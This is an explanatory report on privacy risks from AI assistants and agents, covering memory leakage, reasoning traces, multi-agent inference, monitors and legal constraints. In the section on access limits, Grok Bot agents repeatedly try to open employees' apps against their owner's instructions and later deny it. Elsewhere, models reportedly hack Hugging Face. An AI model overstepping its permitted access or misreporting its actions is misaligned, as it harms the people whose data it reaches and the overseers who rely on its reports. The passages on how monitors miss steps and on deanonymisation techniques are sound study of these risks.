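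Partial help is not always a mistake, though. In September 2025, OpenAI changed the refusal style in its Model Spec to "safe completion", in which a model helps as far as it safely can instead of declining outright. In one of Hussain's cases, ChatGPT refused to infer people's immigration status, calling such inferences invalid, but offered general code for grouping texts and connections without targeting any sensitive attribute. Hussain counts the code as a potentially harmful artifact. HarmBench did not classify the reply as compliance, and it could be what OpenAI wants under the safe-completion approach. Whether the reply was safe depends on what the user could do with the groups, because someone who knew the status of a few people in a group might guess the rest.

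### Photographs of places

Developers have set clearer rules for photographs. After OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, users found that it could often work out where a picture was taken. OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, had added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and was monitoring for abuse. It also defended the ability to recognise places as useful in emergencies.

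The image safeguard, as OpenAI described it, depends on whether the model identifies a person. A model can comply by declining to name the person in a picture and still say which street it shows. That is harmless for a holiday photo of a cathedral, but if the picture is a selfie taken at a bedroom window by someone whose name the user already knows, the street is the private fact. The model may be unable to tell from the image whether revealing the location would be harmful, since a picture posted by a friend can look the same as one posted by a woman hiding from her former husband. A rule against locating any image would protect her, but it would also prevent a reporter from using the model to check whether a war video shows the town named in its caption.

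### When refusing is the mistake

OpenAI's examples suggest that it worries a good deal about needless refusals. In the examples for the privacy rule and the alumni directory, it marks five replies as violations, and four of them are refusals. In those four, the model refuses to give the contact details of a mayor's office, to list estate agents in a Texas city, to help at all with contacting Acme, and to convert the directory. Guo and Wolfe's tests can also count such refusals as failures, but Guo and Wolfe do not report how common the refusals are for privacy requests.

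The written rules offer little help to people who have good reasons for less routine requests. OpenAI lets a model give information about a public figure if disclosure is unlikely to cause harm. But suppose a reporter asks an agent to compare an official's land purchases with his salary. If the comparison suggests bribery, publishing it will harm the official, which is the point of the story. A sensible reading of the exception would count only unjustified harm, but OpenAI does not define it that way.

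The reporter cannot get an exception by explaining the request. OpenAI states that there is no "good cause" exception to its rules on restricted content, which include the privacy rule, even for seemingly legitimate research. This is strict, but a stalker could copy any reason that a reporter, a tenant or a nervous first date could give. In one of Hussain's prompts, a supposed data protection auditor asks how a bad actor could infer customers' sexual orientation from their purchases, and says he wants to write controls against it. A refusal counts as the safe result in the study, but a real auditor might send the same message, and refusing him would be a failure.

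Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and choosing the reply that works best as a policy for all of them. Suppose 1,000 people ask where a named woman now lives, of whom 990 want to return a parcel and 10 are people she has fled. Refusing does little harm to the 990, who can return the parcel to the sender, and it may save her life. If 1,000 people instead ask whether a named landlord holds the legally required licence, refusing deprives many tenants of a useful check and protects almost nobody. The method depends on guessing who the senders are, but it at least bases the decision on the consequences of answering rather than the type of information.

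A model that refuses to infer private facts can also block a defence against inference. Adversarial anonymisation, for example, works only if a model will guess the writer's attributes. A person checking her own post before publishing it has to ask the same question as someone who wants to expose her, such as where the author lives, and the request does not show which of them is asking.

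## What changes when agents have memory and tools and share out work?

Ines's assistant already holds her private information, so it can expose her without investigating her. It can do this in at least three ways during ordinary work.

An assistant with memory can carry a fact from one setting into another. Suppose the assistant learns about Ines's dialysis while booking her transport to the clinic. Months later it writes to her landlord about a broken boiler and adds that she feels the cold after treatment. Her treatment was relevant to booking transport but didn't belong in a letter to her landlord, so mentioning it there breaks the norms contextual integrity describes.

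An agent's actions can reveal a conclusion that it never states in a message. If an insurer's agent quotes Ines $240 to cover a trip and a colleague of the same age $60, the colleague can guess from the two prices that Ines has a serious illness.

When agents share out work, each can answer properly and the combined answers can still reveal something private. Nadia's manager might ask a calendar agent for a list of staff who will be away from June, a travel agent for those who have dropped out of work trips, and a facilities agent for those who want a parking space near the door. Each list has several names, but only Nadia's is on all three, so her manager may guess that she is pregnant.

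### Remembered facts in the wrong setting

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models limit their use of remembered facts to the settings where they are appropriate. The researchers invented ten people, each with about 147 facts in memory and about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task, answering as three people with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. On average, a task had 7 necessary facts and 84 inappropriate ones.

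Some of the mistakes were serious. In one reply about a lease, a model told the landlord that the state nursing board had suspended the user's licence. Another reply, written for emergency room staff, listed the user's legal fees and a withheld bonus.

The table counts a fact as revealed if any of five replies to any unsuitable task stated it.

| Model | Facts revealed in an unsuitable task | Necessary facts shared |
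|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

Mireshghallah and colleagues describe a trade-off between withholding facts and sharing necessary ones. Their comparison of models only partly supports this, since GPT-5 revealed fewer facts it should have withheld than o3 or Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and also shared more of the necessary ones. The trade-off was clearer when they gave GPT-5 stricter privacy instructions, which led it to share fewer facts of both kinds.

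Violations increased with use. With one reply per task, GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts inappropriately after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five replies per task, the figure reached 25.1%, because the model revealed different facts each time it answered the same prompt. If a model states a fact with probability *p* in each of *n* replies, the probability that it does so at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 1%, this probability is 33% after 40 replies and 87% after 200.

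The total can only rise, so some growth was inevitable. Counting this way is still reasonable, because nobody can take back a sent email. But the total combines facts revealed to landlords, doctors and banks, who mostly don't talk to one another, so it overstates what any one of them learns. The 9.6% is also closer to ordinary use than the 25.1%, since people usually send only one reply. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that a large part of the published dataset lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

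Agents that work for companies have a similar problem. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues) simulated office tasks in which an agent retrieves internal information and has to pass on the essential parts while withholding the sensitive ones. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%.

An agent's memory may also contain things that the user never told it, so a list of the secrets she has shared would miss any that the agent has guessed. In *The Personalization Mirage*, models began with three facts about an invented person and updated a stored profile over eight rounds. GPT-5.5's profile grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125, while the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano's stayed at about 15. The test used only two invented people, and the prompt told the models to keep earlier attributes, so the difference between models is more informative than the growth.

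### Secrets spread over several conversations

CIMemories measures direct leakage, in which a model states a fact from its memory. The judge counted a fact as revealed only if the reply stated it in full, so the assistant's email to Mark would not have counted as a leak.

Tests in which the sensitive fact must be inferred are much rarer. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that four existing benchmarks for agents and memory, including CIMemories, supply that fact in full. The tests by Huang and colleagues, in which a recipient guessed an illness from a hotel request, are one exception. Yang and colleagues built another, MemJoin, with 288 invented cases.

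In a typical case, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. In a later session, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. The sessions reveal only in combination that the user will attend counselling there on that date. The agent then gets an ordinary task that doesn't require this information. To check the cases, the researchers had three models try to infer the secret. All three had to fail when given any single session, and at least two had to succeed when given the full history.

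They tested six memory systems, with a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, writing the replies. Its prompt included an instruction not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. A case counted as a leak if at least two of three replies stated the whole secret, including the service, the place and the date. Leaks occurred in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when the model had the complete transcripts.

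One experiment separated the facts from the links between them. Yang and colleagues replaced the names and reference numbers that several records shared with a different label in each place. They then compared 207 cases in which the service, place and date were still visible:

| What the model saw | Leaks before | Leaks after |
|---|---|---|
| Records from A-Mem, a memory system | 16.4% | 7.7% |
| Records from MemGPT, a memory system | 15.0% | 1.9% |
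| The complete history | 25.6% | 8.7% |

A filter that searched the records for those three details would have found them before and after the change, even though the risk had fallen by half or more. The change also made the model refuse more often and made it less helpful on tasks that needed information from the records.

Other defences had mixed results. A stronger privacy instruction halved leaks with MemGPT but hardly changed them with A-Mem. Masking personal details in the records stopped the leaks but cut the share of tasks completed with A-Mem from 20.2% to 5.2%. A second model that checked each reply before it went out removed nearly all the leaks, but it was given information about what the agent was allowed to share for each task, which a real assistant would have to work out for itself.

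The models tested had at most 31 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-9B completed only about a fifth of the tasks at best, so the rates may not hold for leading models. The rates also exclude partial leaks, such as a reply that revealed the counselling but not the date, though the user might mind that just as much.

### What actions and routine replies reveal

A check on outgoing messages would not catch the insurer's two prices, because each is just a number. Limits on what actions reveal, such as Cundy and Ermon's, are meant for cases like this.

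An agent's replies can reveal what is in its memory even when they don't mention it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections of one invented user's memories and set it routine tasks. They then trained a program to infer from the replies which memories the model had been given. The program detected 64% of the memories that were present and wrongly reported about 32% of those that were absent. A language model that looked only for explicit mentions detected 8% of the memories that were present and wrongly reported 2% of those that were absent.

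The difference is smaller than it looks, because the trained program guessed much more freely. When the researchers made it as cautious as the other model, it detected 14%. It could still sometimes detect a memory that the reply never discussed, presumably because the memory had influenced the wording. The result comes from one model and one user profile. The method also requires that the observer can first study replies from the same model.

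### Private data in the reasoning

Many agents now run on reasoning models, which write a long working text, called a reasoning trace, before the answer. Users and developers often assume that nobody else will see it. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) examined the contents of these traces in *Leaky Thoughts*. They tested 13 open models, some of them reasoning models, as personal assistants. In the main test, which used 20 invented users with 26 details each, the models had to decide whether to share a particular detail in a particular situation, such as a user's age when booking a restaurant.

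The models were instructed to write placeholders such as "name" in their reasoning instead of the real details. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of reasoning traces or fewer, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, did so in 5%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained private data. The reasoning was not always hidden, because the models continued it in the answer 5.6% of the time on average.

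Longer reasoning reduced leaks in the models' answers but made private data more common in their reasoning traces. When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens (pieces of words) instead of 175, the share of answers without a leak rose by about 10 percentage points, and the share of traces containing private data rose by about 12. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the private details in each finished trace with placeholders before the model answered. Privacy improved by 3 points on average, but the rate at which the models shared details they should have shared fell by 8 points.

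Newer models still reveal protected information in their reasoning. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested four families of models that held protected records about other people. In 3% to 49% of complete replies, the protected information appeared only in the reasoning. For Qwen3 8B, turning reasoning on reduced leaks in the answer from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies then leaked in the answer, the reasoning or both. Telling the models not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference.

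An assistant has to draw an inference itself before it can keep others from drawing it, so its reasoning trace may state the fact that the email conceals. This does no harm if only Ines can read the trace, but it matters if the company stores the trace or passes it to another agent.

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning makes the final messages safer, and the effect seems to depend on the model and the task. Mireshghallah and colleagues found fewer violations with reasoning. *Loose Lips* (2026), which studied conversations between agents, found that the reasoning versions of Qwen models generally leaked more, and that models that completed more of their tasks tended to leak more. In MemJoin, with everything in A-Mem's store available, reasoning cut Qwen3.5-9B's leaks from 14.9% of cases to 5.2% but raised the larger Qwen3.8-27B's from 14.9% to 17.4%.

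### Separate agents with separate answers

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested what happens when several agents each hold part of a secret. In one example, the first agent matches customer numbers to names, the second matches them to purchases, and the third holds insurance claims. A questioner learns that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and concludes that he is worried about his heart.

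The researchers wrote 119 scenarios with harmful and harmless questions, both of which required answers from several agents. The questioner was a language model, Qwen3-32B, which received a correct plan for what to ask. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of harmful inferences that failed, and the second is the share of harmless inferences that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
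|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons step by step | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| It also knows the dangerous combinations and past questions | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| It also estimates what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| One agent votes several times, and any vote can block | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
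| Agents pool their records and vote, and any vote can block | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

The Qwen agents showed no sign of telling harmful questions from harmless ones when they used only step-by-step reasoning. The questioner failed in 31.1% of the harmful cases and 31.1% of the harmless ones. Gemini's two rates also match each other. Patil and colleagues counted every failed inference as a block, though many may have been the questioner's own mistakes.

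The stronger defences clearly helped, but none was close to reliable. The strictest measure was the share of paired scenarios in which the harmless question succeeded and the corresponding harmful one failed. Gemini agents that voted together did best on it, at 61.8%. Pooling records also creates a privacy risk, because it puts questions and answers that the company had kept apart into one shared record, which a thief with access could read without having to question the agents.

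More importantly, every defence except the simplest started with a list of the combinations that would reveal something sensitive. A company could write such a list for three tables with known columns, but not for everyday details like Ines's. The figures don't show how often such attacks would succeed in practice, because the questioner's ready-made plan helps the attack and the list helps the defence.

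### Training agents to respect the setting

Developers can also train a model to judge which facts suit a task. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used GPT-4 to write about 700 examples. Each one has a task and a mixture of details, some of which the task requires and some of which the agent should withhold. The model reasons about whether each detail is appropriate to share and then writes its reply, which earns the score

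*R* = (required keywords present ÷ all required keywords) − (restricted keywords present ÷ all restricted keywords).

A reply in the wrong format scores −1. In all six models tested, the training raised the share of replies that included all the required information and none of the restricted information. That share rose from 29.7% to 48.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 24.5% to 73.4% for Mistral-7B. Lan and colleagues also report up to 40% less leakage on PrivacyLens, a separate human-labelled test of assistants that use tools.

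The score is a disclosure-level rule expressed as a number. Suppose the required keywords were Ines's free days, the part of town and her food, and the restricted ones were "dialysis" and "kidney failure". The email that exposed her to Mark would get the maximum score of 1.

*It Takes Two* (2026) uses self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs, to reduce leakage on CIMemories. It reports that after 48 tasks, Qwen3-4B had revealed about 26% of facts in an unsuitable setting without additional training, about 21% with Lan and colleagues' method, and under 5% with self-distillation. However, CIMemories measures only direct leakage.

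MemJoin provides some evidence that this kind of training also reduces inferences. Yang and colleagues tested a model that Lan and colleagues had trained and released, and it stated fewer of the combined secrets than the same model without the training. The benefit therefore extends somewhat beyond listed keywords. But the trained model still stated some of the secrets, and it completed fewer of the tasks that depended on what it remembered.

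Later training can also weaken a model's privacy protections. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it share memories where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own work would therefore need to repeat the privacy tests afterwards, even if none of its training examples concerned private information.

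## Which constraints could hold as AI systems become more capable?

Privacy training makes an agent share less, but it doesn't reliably stop the agent from helping someone piece together a secret. Developers, employers and legislators can constrain an agent in at least five other ways, and a hypothetical request shows how they differ.

Tomas, an engineer at a ferry company with 500 employees, runs an anonymous account called Bilge Notes that describes skipped safety checks. Helen, the operations manager, asks her AI assistant to find out who runs it. The assistant can search the web and open the company's email, shift rota and sick-leave records. The posts show that the writer works in an engine room, as 40 employees do. Ten of those 40 have rest breaks that match the times of the posts. One post mentions a knee operation in March, when only two of the 10 were on sick leave. If all 500 employees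 were equally likely to be the writer at first, the probability that it is Tomas rises from 0.2% to 2.5%, then 10%, then 50%.

Helen may want to punish the writer or ask about a dangerous engine. A passenger receiving threats from an anonymous account might send the same request.

### Limit what the agent can open or keep

The company could let the assistant open the rota only when it is planning shifts, and block it from the leave records entirely. With only the posts and a staff list, the assistant might not be able to narrow the search beyond the 40 engineers. Whoever sets these limits has to know which files each task needs, but doesn't have to know what the files imply together. The limits would make extra work for managers with ordinary tasks, such as arranging cover for someone who is ill.

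Removing an agent's access to sensitive data works better than telling it to be discreet. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers put a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in an agent's mailbox. The agent refused to give the Social Security number to someone other than its owner. But when the same person asked for the full email, the agent forwarded it unredacted, which it could not have done without access to that message.

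Agents may also look for other ways to get access. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents made 31 attempts in five days to open apps on employees' accounts at NewCore, a company that sells security for agents. One bot's owner had told it four times not to act on its own. The attempts failed, so whatever blocked them worked better than the instruction. The article also describes how Signal, an encrypted messaging app, blocked screenshots to stop agents built into phones from reading messages that way. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, called the remedy incomplete because an agent might find the same messages in the phone's files.

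Retention limits address a different problem, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes as agents moving information between settings that users would normally keep separate. A company can give an agent a separate memory for each setting, or delete what the agent learned during a task once the task is over. In *AI SNITCHES*, the campaign group Fight for the Future says people should be able to see, change and purge everything their AI collects about them. That would help Ines, but not Tomas, because the assistant investigating him belongs to Helen.

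If the 40 engineers look the same in everything the assistant can see, better reasoning will not tell them apart. But a more capable assistant may notice differences that a weaker one misses. For example, it might compare the style of the posts with company emails, and then it would not need the leave records.

### Can a developer remove a fact from a model's knowledge?

A developer could try to keep a private fact out of a model by deleting it from the training data. This may fail if the remaining data imply the fact.

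In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave five large cities labels such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a known city at least 2,000 km away. No statement gave the labelled city's name or country. One statement put City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney. A single distance places a city on a circle, and a few circles together fix its position.

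The researchers then asked the model which country City 50337 was in and what people commonly ate there. The prompt contained none of the distances, and the model could not reason in writing before it answered. It could still identify the city as Paris, and across the five cities it consistently beat a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses. Another task resembled the exclusive-or example. Each training example gave only whether the sum of several hidden bits was odd or even, yet the models beat the baseline at identifying the individual bits. When the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of in the training data, GPT-3.5 essentially failed at both tasks. It had therefore probably inferred the hidden facts during training.

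Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the mathematical functions they tried. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks where they compared the two models. However, the models had thousands of clues to each city, and there are probably far fewer clues to an ordinary person's home town. The researchers did not test facts about people.

Later work has found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a result by Betley and colleagues from the same year, in which models could describe the behaviour developers had trained them to display. The paper itself studies how models use facts from earlier training to draw conclusions about examples they see later. That is closer to Tomas's situation, because a model that had learned about his work and his knee in training might connect them with his posts. Neither result shows a model recovering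 a deleted private fact from ordinary training data. Deleting the fact probably still reduces the risk, but a developer can't assume that the model can't infer it.

### Forbid the purpose or the target

A developer could forbid its agents from naming the owner of an anonymous account or compiling a file on a private person. An agent could then refuse Helen's request as soon as it read it, without having to count clues. OpenAI's usage policies already ban unauthorised profiling by customers.

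A rule about purposes requires the agent to know why Helen is asking, and she can give any reason she likes. A rule about targets is easier to apply, because the agent can usually see that an account doesn't show a real name. But it would also make the agent refuse the threatened passenger, and Tomas himself if he wanted to check how well hidden he was. The agent could still help the passenger save the threats and report them to the platform or the police.

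In the dossier study, 42% of participants thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people and 14% thought they should usually help, according to 爱范儿. The participants were not representative of the public, since they had volunteered for an investigation and many had just read unsettling things about themselves.

Better models should be able to recognise more disguised requests, such as a question about which engineers were off sick in March, but they can also do more with a request that looks innocent. iTnews' *AI can unmask online users for just a few dollars each* reports that commercial safeguards did not stop Lermen and colleagues' system from identifying people. Helen can also do more with a partial answer as she comes to need less help. If the assistant refuses to name anyone but lists the ten engineers with matching rest breaks, she may be able to work out what it withheld.

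### Judge the whole task

A monitor that reads the full record of a task can detect a pattern that no single step reveals. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that one task in 10,000 is an attempt to identify someone. Helen's assistant summarises the posts, lists the engineers, compares posting times with the rota and searches the leave records for a knee operation. If each step is ten times as common in such attempts as in other tasks, and the steps are independent, one step raises the probability of an attempt to only 0.1%, while all four raise it to 50%. If Helen splits the steps equally between two companies' assistants, each company's monitor has a record of only two steps, which raise the probability to 1%.

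The monitor therefore needs the whole history, including earlier sessions and work done by other agents. This conflicts with deleting data after each task, and it means a company keeps records of people's medical questions and family disputes to catch a few investigators. The threatened passenger might also trigger an alarm, because her steps would look much like Helen's.

AudAgent, a tool built by researchers at Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), compares an agent's actions with a company's privacy policy or the user's own preferences and flags risky ones. According to RIT's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents*, terms such as "personal information" are too broad for meaningful checks. A rule against matching anonymous accounts to staff records would be easier to check. The record of the agent's actions also has to come from the software around the agent,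 not from the agent's own report. NewCore said that Grok Bot, for example, denied what it had done.

More capable agents may leave less for a monitor to find. The agent built by Paleka and colleagues sometimes tried many possible web addresses to find unlisted parts of a site, which would stand out in a log. It also inferred people's time zones from the timestamps on their public code changes, which may look like ordinary browsing. If a model reaches a conclusion without writing it down, as in the test with the hidden cities, that conclusion may not appear in the log at all. A better monitor could interpret ambiguous steps more accurately, but it can't judge steps that are missing from the log.

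### Estimate what the recipient could work out

In this design, a second model, the checker, reads each reply before the assistant sends it. The checker estimates the probability that each employee owns the account, before and after the reply. Suppose it blocks any reply that would raise anyone's probability by more than 10 percentage points in total across replies. It would let the assistant tell Helen that the writer works in an engine room, and then that the timing of the posts fits ten people. Each of the ten would then be at 10%, up 9.8 points from 0.2%. It would block the result from the leave records, which would raise two people to 50% each.

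This comes closest to the rule that people like Ines and Tomas presumably want, because each decision takes account of earlier replies. But to find out that a reply would point to Tomas, the checker must itself draw the forbidden inference that the evidence points to him. It doesn't need to know whether he runs the account, but its working is already a shortlist of suspects, which a thief could steal or Helen's employer could demand. A model that had learned never to identify anonymous writers could not make this check.

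A developer can reduce the danger by running the checker separately, limiting its output to "allow" or "block", and deleting its reasoning. A block may still reveal something. If the assistant can report on the rota but not on the leave records, Helen learns where to look and can open those records herself. To avoid this, the checker would have to decide without looking at the real evidence, as a simulatable auditor does, and would then block many harmless answers too.

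A checker that is weaker than the recipient will miss some inferences, sometimes because it lacks information the recipient has. For example, if Helen remembers Tomas limping in March, she may be almost certain it is him once she has the list of ten, while the checker still assigns him a probability of 10%.

In other cases the checker lacks ability. Wen and Li's tests on masked interviews suggest how much a weak checker can miss. Suppose a publisher had used GPT-4.1 Mini as a checker and released the 73.4% of interviews in which it failed to identify the speaker. GPT-5.6 Terra identified 79.0% of all the speakers. Even if these included everyone the weaker model had identified, the remaining 52.4% of all speakers would be in the released interviews. Terra could therefore have identified the speakers in at least 71% of the interviews released.

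A developer can use its strongest model as the checker, and update it as recipients get better models. This may be enough for messages that matter only briefly. But recipients can analyze old messages again with each new model. The developer could add a safety margin by lowering the threshold or by assuming recipients know more than they probably do, but nobody knows how large the margin should be.

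A better checker also finds more connections between ordinary facts and private ones, so it will block more replies at the same threshold. When Patil and colleagues had agents estimate what a questioner knew and wanted, this prevented most harmful inferences but also many harmless ones.

### Make investigations slower, costlier or riskier

Society can also restore some of the practical obstacles that used to protect people. AI companies can verify users' identities and cap requests. Websites can make it harder to collect posts in bulk. Legislators can make people pay for the harm an investigation causes.

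A cap on volume does little to protect Tomas, because Helen has only one target. It is a bigger obstacle for an agency that wants to unmask 100,000 critics. If each verified user could try to identify five accounts a day, the job would take 20,000 user-days, or 20 days with 1,000 users. To enforce the cap, the company would have to recognise which requests are attempts to identify someone. A general cap on requests avoids this problem but restricts every user.

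Websites can restrict bulk collection of their users' posts, whichever model an investigator uses. *Profiling Hacker News users based on their comments* (Willison, 2026) describes pasting a user's last 1,000 comments into a model with the instruction "Profile this user". The comments were easy to get because a public interface supplies them to any web page that requests them. Lermen wants platforms to restrict bulk collection and AI companies to monitor for this kind of misuse, according to The Verge Today's *AI agents unmask anonymous online accounts*. Restricting bulk collection would also hinder archivists and academics, and it would not stop Helen from reading a few hundred posts by hand.

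If an AI company required identity checks, someone hiding from a violent partner would have to give it her name before she could ask for help, and the company would then hold one more record that could expose her.

Legal liability can be put in terms of the earlier inequality. With penalties, an investigation is worth paying for when

*p* × *V* > *c* + *q* × *L*,

where *q* is the chance that the investigator has to pay a penalty and *L* is its size. The recruiter who expected $150 of benefit would buy a $100 dossier if she faced no penalty. A 2% chance of a $10,000 penalty adds $200 to her expected cost, so the dossier would not be worth ordering even if it were free. The penalty therefore continues to deter her as agents become cheaper, although better agents may also raise *p*, the chance of finding something useful. The weak point is *q*, because people rarely learn that someone has investigated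 them. A duty on employers to tell applicants about such searches would raise it.

It is less clear who should pay. In an interview with the Daily Caller News Foundation, security expert Bruce Schneier compares whoever releases an agent to the owner of a dog that bites. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a reason for holding companies responsible. Its *Data protection and privacy risks* notes that developers and deployers don't fully control how an agent behaves, but they do control whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept.

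California is among a dozen US states suing OpenAI over an alleged lack of safety measures, and its complaint cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked another company, Hugging Face. Hacking is already illegal, but collecting public facts about Tomas may not be, so liability for that would first require a law making it wrongful. Paleka and colleagues warn that without legal limits, AI gives governments and others unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy. A government that wants to unmask its critics is unlikely to pass a law that stops it from doing so.

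### How the five designs compare

| Constraint | What someone has to know | Cost to legitimate users | If the agent improves | If the recipient improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on access and retention | Which files each task needs | More work by hand | It may find other routes or subtler clues | Information that never reached the recipient stays protected |
| Banned purposes and targets | Whom the request concerns and sometimes why | Refusals for people with good reasons | It recognises more disguised requests but does more with innocent-looking ones | Partial answers become more useful |
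| Review of the whole task | Every step, including work done elsewhere | Stored records and false alarms | It may need fewer visible steps | Results that pass review reveal more |
| Check on inferences | What the recipient knows and can work out | Blocked harmless replies | The check improves if the checker does too | A checker that falls behind misses more |
| Limits on scale, and liability | Who the users are and who caused harm | Identity checks and delays | Each permitted request achieves more | Fewer requests are needed, but penalties still apply |

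If agents and recipients both become more capable, limits on access and legal penalties should lose the least effectiveness, because neither depends on predicting what someone will infer. But limits on access protect only information that the recipient can't get elsewhere, and penalties deter only people who can be caught. The inference check depends most on keeping pace with recipients, but it is the only one of the five constraints designed to catch an unexpected combination, such as Ines's timetable and food list.

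The most useful protections for Tomas would be denying the assistant access to the leave records and having it refuse to name the account's owner. Neither requires a model to estimate what Helen might conclude. Even with both in place, Helen could still compare the rota and the leave records herself.

### Testing models before release

Paleka's team proposes that AI companies prioritize preventing the misuse of their models for invasive investigations of ordinary people. 爱范儿 reports that the team wants developers to assess this risk before releasing a model, as they do for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Some of the researchers work at METR, a US non-profit that tests the abilities of advanced AI models.

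The study's contest with professional investigators suggests how such a test could work. A developer could recruit consenting volunteers, write questions about their private lives in advance and measure how many the model answers correctly at different budgets, first with its safeguards off and then with them on. The difference would show how much the safeguards achieve, and comparing successive models would show how quickly the cost of an investigation is falling. Each test would need new volunteers, because a later model might learn published answers in training. The developer would also have to protect the resulting dossiers.

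It is harder to decide what test result should delay a release. Existing agents match professional investigators on these questions at a small fraction of the cost, so a limit based on raw ability would probably rule out models that are already on sale. A limit on what the model achieves with its safeguards on would be more practical. The developer's tests would have to include attempts to split the job into innocent-looking steps, because using only blunt requests for a dossier would mostly measure whether the model refuses them.

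The 爱范儿 report, published three days after the study, mentions no response from any developer. AI companies know about the underlying problem. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, advised Lermen's team on its study of anonymous accounts, according to iTnews, but this does not commit any company to running the proposed test.

### Do openly available models make these limits pointless?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without the developer's monitoring, account checks or usage caps, and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Helen could use one if her assistant refused her request. Meta's Llama 2, an early example, was free to download in 2023. In the tests by Staab and colleagues, it was less accurate than GPT-4 but refused none of the requests.

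Criminals may not even need to run a model themselves. Xataka's *Un nuevo malware no solo roba tus contraseñas* (roughly "New malware doesn't only steal your passwords") describes Volta-Autodoxer, malware that security researchers at Talos discovered. It steals passwords, browser data and other files from a victim's computer. An AI model then turns them into a dossier with the victim's location, employer and approximate age, and ranks the victim's assets by how profitable they would be to exploit. The program reaches its models through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. Xataka does not say whether these models are open-weight, so the case mainly shows that a developer's limits can also fail when criminals use its models through an intermediary. An assistant developer's rules also don't bind specialist firms such as Clearview, which is testing its own investigation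 tool.

The objection is strongest against refusals, monitoring and caps on investigations, since a determined person can avoid all of them by switching models. These measures may still stop people who act on impulse, such as a jealous ex-partner with no technical skills, at least until unrestricted tools become as easy to use. A developer could estimate how much protection they add by also running its pre-release tests on the best open-weight model. If that model finds the same facts at the same price, refusing does little to protect people from anyone willing to switch.

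An investigator with an open-weight model still needs information about the target. The agent in the dossier study relied partly on commercial databases, including services that search data from past leaks, according to SecurityLab, a Russian news site. Lawmakers could restrict those services and websites could limit bulk access to old posts, and both measures would apply whatever model the investigator runs. Liability also applies to Helen's conduct, so a court could penalise her company for dismissing Tomas even if the court did not know which model had named him.

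The objection is much weaker against limits on a person's own assistant. Ines's assistant holds facts about her that a stranger's model can't find online. Open-weight models may help Mark interpret the email he receives, but they can't give him a timetable that the assistant never sent.
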